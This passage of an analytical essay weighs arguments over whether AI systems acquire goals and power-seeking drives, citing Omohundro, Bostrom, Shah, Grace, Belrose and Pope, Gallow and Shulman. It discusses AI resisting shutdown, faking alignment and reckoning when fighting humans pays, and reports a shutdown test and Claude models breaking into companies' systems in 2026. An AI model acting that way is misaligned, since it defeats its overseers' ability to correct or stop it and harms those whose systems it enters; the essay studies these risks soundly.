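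This is a good reason to think that a goal supplied by designers can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that any particular system will have instrumental goals. Hypothetical necessity concerns what must be true if an end is to be achieved. A bed must be stable if people are to sleep on it, for example, but the carpenter makes it stable, not the bed. For an AI system to bring about what an end requires, something in the system has to respond to that requirement. Many ends also require very little. A model can translate a page without acquiring another computer.

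### What the thermostat lacks

A thermostat needs electricity to achieve its goal of holding a room at 20 degrees, but it does nothing to protect its power supply. *The Road to Wanting*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists what a thermostat lacks: it does not predict the consequences of its actions, search for actions that would have the right consequences, or learn from what happens. If its thermometer sticks at a reading below the target temperature, it will run the heater indefinitely.

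Responsible Intelligent Systems objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space it searches. That is true of ordinary chess programs, which predict and search only within chess. Anyone can switch Stockfish off while it is winning, because it considers only positions on the board. To resist being switched off, Omohundro's robot would need a model of the wider world that included itself and the person reaching for the plug.

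It would also need a goal that covers games it has not started. Bostrom says that an agent has a reason to preserve itself if its final goal "extends some way into the future". A robot whose only goal is to find the best move in the current position has no reason to secure electricity for next week. The philosopher John Danaher notes another condition in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis against critics, he appeals to the possibility of final goals that are stable over time and overwhelming, meaning they override everything else.

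The table compares the thin sense of "goal", which a thermostat satisfies, with the demanding sense that the argument needs.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Coding agent | System in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects for disturbances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts what its actions will lead to | No | Yes, on the board | Yes | Yes |
| Can take its own shutdown into account | No | No | Yes | Yes |
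| How far ahead its goal reaches | No further than the present temperature | The end of the game | Usually the end of the task | Far beyond any one task |
| Keeps the same goal in unfamiliar situations | Within a narrow range | Only in chess | Uncertain | Yes |

The last two rows are in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce what they describe, because wanting is an effective way to get things done. A driver who learns the map can find a way between any two points, while a driver who memorises a series of turns can follow only one route. Training a system on many long and varied tasks should therefore favour general planning over memorised routines. Soares develops this idea in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it ejected the oranges someone had put in it, moved to the pantry, filled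 itself with apples and plugged itself in.

A reply to Soares's post objects that a system good at working out which action would produce the most X may be equally good at working out which would produce the most Y, and need not want either. A satellite navigation program can plan a route to any address, but it isn't trying to go anywhere. This seems right, so skill at planning doesn't by itself give a system a lasting goal. But developers connect planners to tools and give them tasks, and the resulting system is steering toward something, at least until the task is done.

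### Whether coherence brings goals with it

Omohundro gives another reason to expect stable goals, from economics. Suppose a woman prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She will pay to move from one city to the next, and after three trips costing $100 each, she will be back where she started and $300 poorer. She can avoid such losses by following expected utility theory, which means acting as if she gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Omohundro expects that a system able to modify itself will remove its inconsistencies and so come closer and closer to acting this way.

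In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah argues that this reasoning doesn't establish that a system would have the kind of goal that makes it dangerous, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a creature lies on the ground and twitches, we can define a function that assigns 1 to twitching exactly as it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The creature is perfectly rational by that standard, but it is harmless. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations similarly used a reward for doing exactly what the policy does. The woman who travelled in a circle may also be rational, if she wanted a round trip.

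Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives two replies to Shah. One is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while the risk depends on what is likely. A coherent system could twitch forever, but few of the ways a system might become more coherent would lead to that.

The other reply is that a system can look coherent from outside and still have a reason to change. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by limiting it to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the morning classes the upgrade added. If the program has a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though someone could say it wanted exactly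 this series of purchases. Grace compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other arguing over whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we should expect only the second to drive off once the couple has settled the argument.

Grace's replies restore a weak connection between coherence and goals. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It also may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. Shah's point therefore still rules out any quick inference from "intelligent" to "has a dangerous goal". But systems could still acquire goals in a more ordinary way, since companies train them to finish long tasks because customers will pay for it.

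### Whether a goal is a part of the machine

Grace's example assumes that preferences are something inside the program. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope question this assumption. They call it goal realism, the view that a system's goal is a distinct internal item that causes its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a convenient way to summarise and predict patterns of behaviour.

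Belrose and Pope criticise a counting argument about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' aims. A great many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training, if only as a means to something else, and very few of them are what the developers intended. Proponents conclude that training will probably produce an unintended goal. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything useful. Suppose a network learns the right answers to 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, so if training picked one at random, the network would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. In practice, networks often do very well on questions they have not seen, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

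The natural reply is to weight the possibilities by how easily training finds them. With this weighting, the counting argument's question still makes sense, but its answer no longer follows. Counting goals would not have predicted either of two results from training. In CoinRun, "go right" was evidently easier to learn than "get the coin", so the bias in training favoured a goal the designers did not intend. When Anthropic trained models to give ethical advice, the good behaviour carried over to dilemmas the models faced themselves.

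Another reply is that the danger does not depend on goal realism, the view that a machine's goal is a separate component rather than a summary of what its parts do together. A torpedo that reliably follows ships is just as dangerous to their crews if reductionism about goals is true. The maze agent that went to the top right corner did so in mazes it had never seen, and nobody had to find a goal inside it to predict this.

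If a single goal controls everything a system does, we can expect it to keep doing so in situations unlike any in training, including one where the system could seize power. If the system's "goal" is only our summary of many habits, we should be less confident about predictions far outside what we have observed, because the summary may stop being accurate just when the stakes are highest. There is some evidence of this from the video game CoinRun, where the part of an agent that estimated reward and the part that chose actions had learned different things.

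An AI system with a patchwork of habits could still be dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the worry that training will leave AI systems with a tangle of strange drives and rules of thumb that earn high rewards in training but lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but finds it less troubling than Yudkowsky and Soares do. The worry doesn't depend on a single goal, so Boudry's complaint doesn't apply to it. But there is less reason to expect a sustained plan to gain power from a tangle of drives than from a single fixed goal.

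### Goals chosen at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to ask what we could expect a system to do if it had a definite goal and was very good at planning, but we had no idea what the goal was. Gallow finds three ways in which even random desires make some kinds of choice more likely than others.

- It will tend to keep its desires as they are. If it will later choose between two outcomes, keeping its present desires ensures that it gets the one it now prefers. If someone replaces those desires with random new ones, it will choose the other outcome half the time.
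- It will tend to leave less to chance. Suppose that it can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and that the value it places on each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will choose the coin toss about 29% of the time, and not a third of the time, because an average of two values is less often very high.
- It will tend to choose whatever gives it more choices later. If one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of nine, its favourite of the ten will be behind the second door 90% of the time.

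Gallow finds no such bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself, and concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that the third bias supports much of their argument. A system has no choices left once people switch it off for good, and it usually has more when it gains money or computing power. If 90% of systems with random goals would choose a door that leads to nine outcomes over a door that leads to one, 99.9% would choose a door that leads to 999. But these figures assume that the system values each outcome separately. A system that only wants today's report to be accurate may be indifferent between all 999, and then the extra choices are worth nothing to it.

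Developers also do not choose goals at random, which could raise or lower the risk. If a company trains an agent to make money, it has chosen a goal for which resources are nearly always useful. If it trains the agent to stop when asked, it has tried to choose a goal that the agent would fail to achieve by resisting shutdown. Gallow calculates what to expect when we know nothing about a system's goal, but we know something about how people trained real systems.

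Even a system that would benefit from more power might not fight for it. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Carl Shulman, 2010) argues that an AI's likelihood of attacking people depends on how well it expects to do by fighting compared with cooperating. Suppose it could achieve 60% of what it wants by cooperating, everything by winning a conflict, and nothing by losing one. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If people plan to replace it soon, and cooperating would therefore get it only 10%, a chance above 10% is enough. Step (f) therefore depends on the system's circumstances as well as its goal, and people control some of those circumstances.

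### Harm from goals that people supply

All of these disputes are about goals that nobody intended or instrumental goals that nobody foresaw, but a machine can do great harm without either. If a thief tells an AI agent to empty strangers' bank accounts and it does, the goal is entirely the thief's. Defenders of the projection view can deny that the agent has goals, but they still have to accept that the harm occurred.

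Some people who deny that machines want anything still recognize dangers in how people use them. According to Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle made an exception for human misuse of computers, which he thought could be dangerous, as it can be with other tools. Fortnow worries more about malicious use and misplaced trust than about hostile AI, and thinks people can work to reduce those risks while they continue developing the technology. Hibbard adds that people may use superintelligent machines to compete with one another and become careless about the dangers as they do.

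The person who supplies the goal doesn't need bad intentions either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that in one well-known shutdown test, a person had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were pursuing cybersecurity tasks that people had set them. In such cases, a defender of the projection view can truthfully say that the final goal was somebody else's. But the person who set the goal did not want everything the machine did to achieve it, so knowing whose goal it was would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

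Norbert Wiener, who co-wrote the 1943 essay about torpedoes, saw a further problem with machines that do what we set them to do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he observed that machines can outperform people at a task without being more intelligent in general, and that we may not understand how a machine does its task until long after it has finished. We may be free in theory to criticise and correct the machine but too slow for this to make any difference, just as a driver who sees a wall may brake too late to avoid hitting it.
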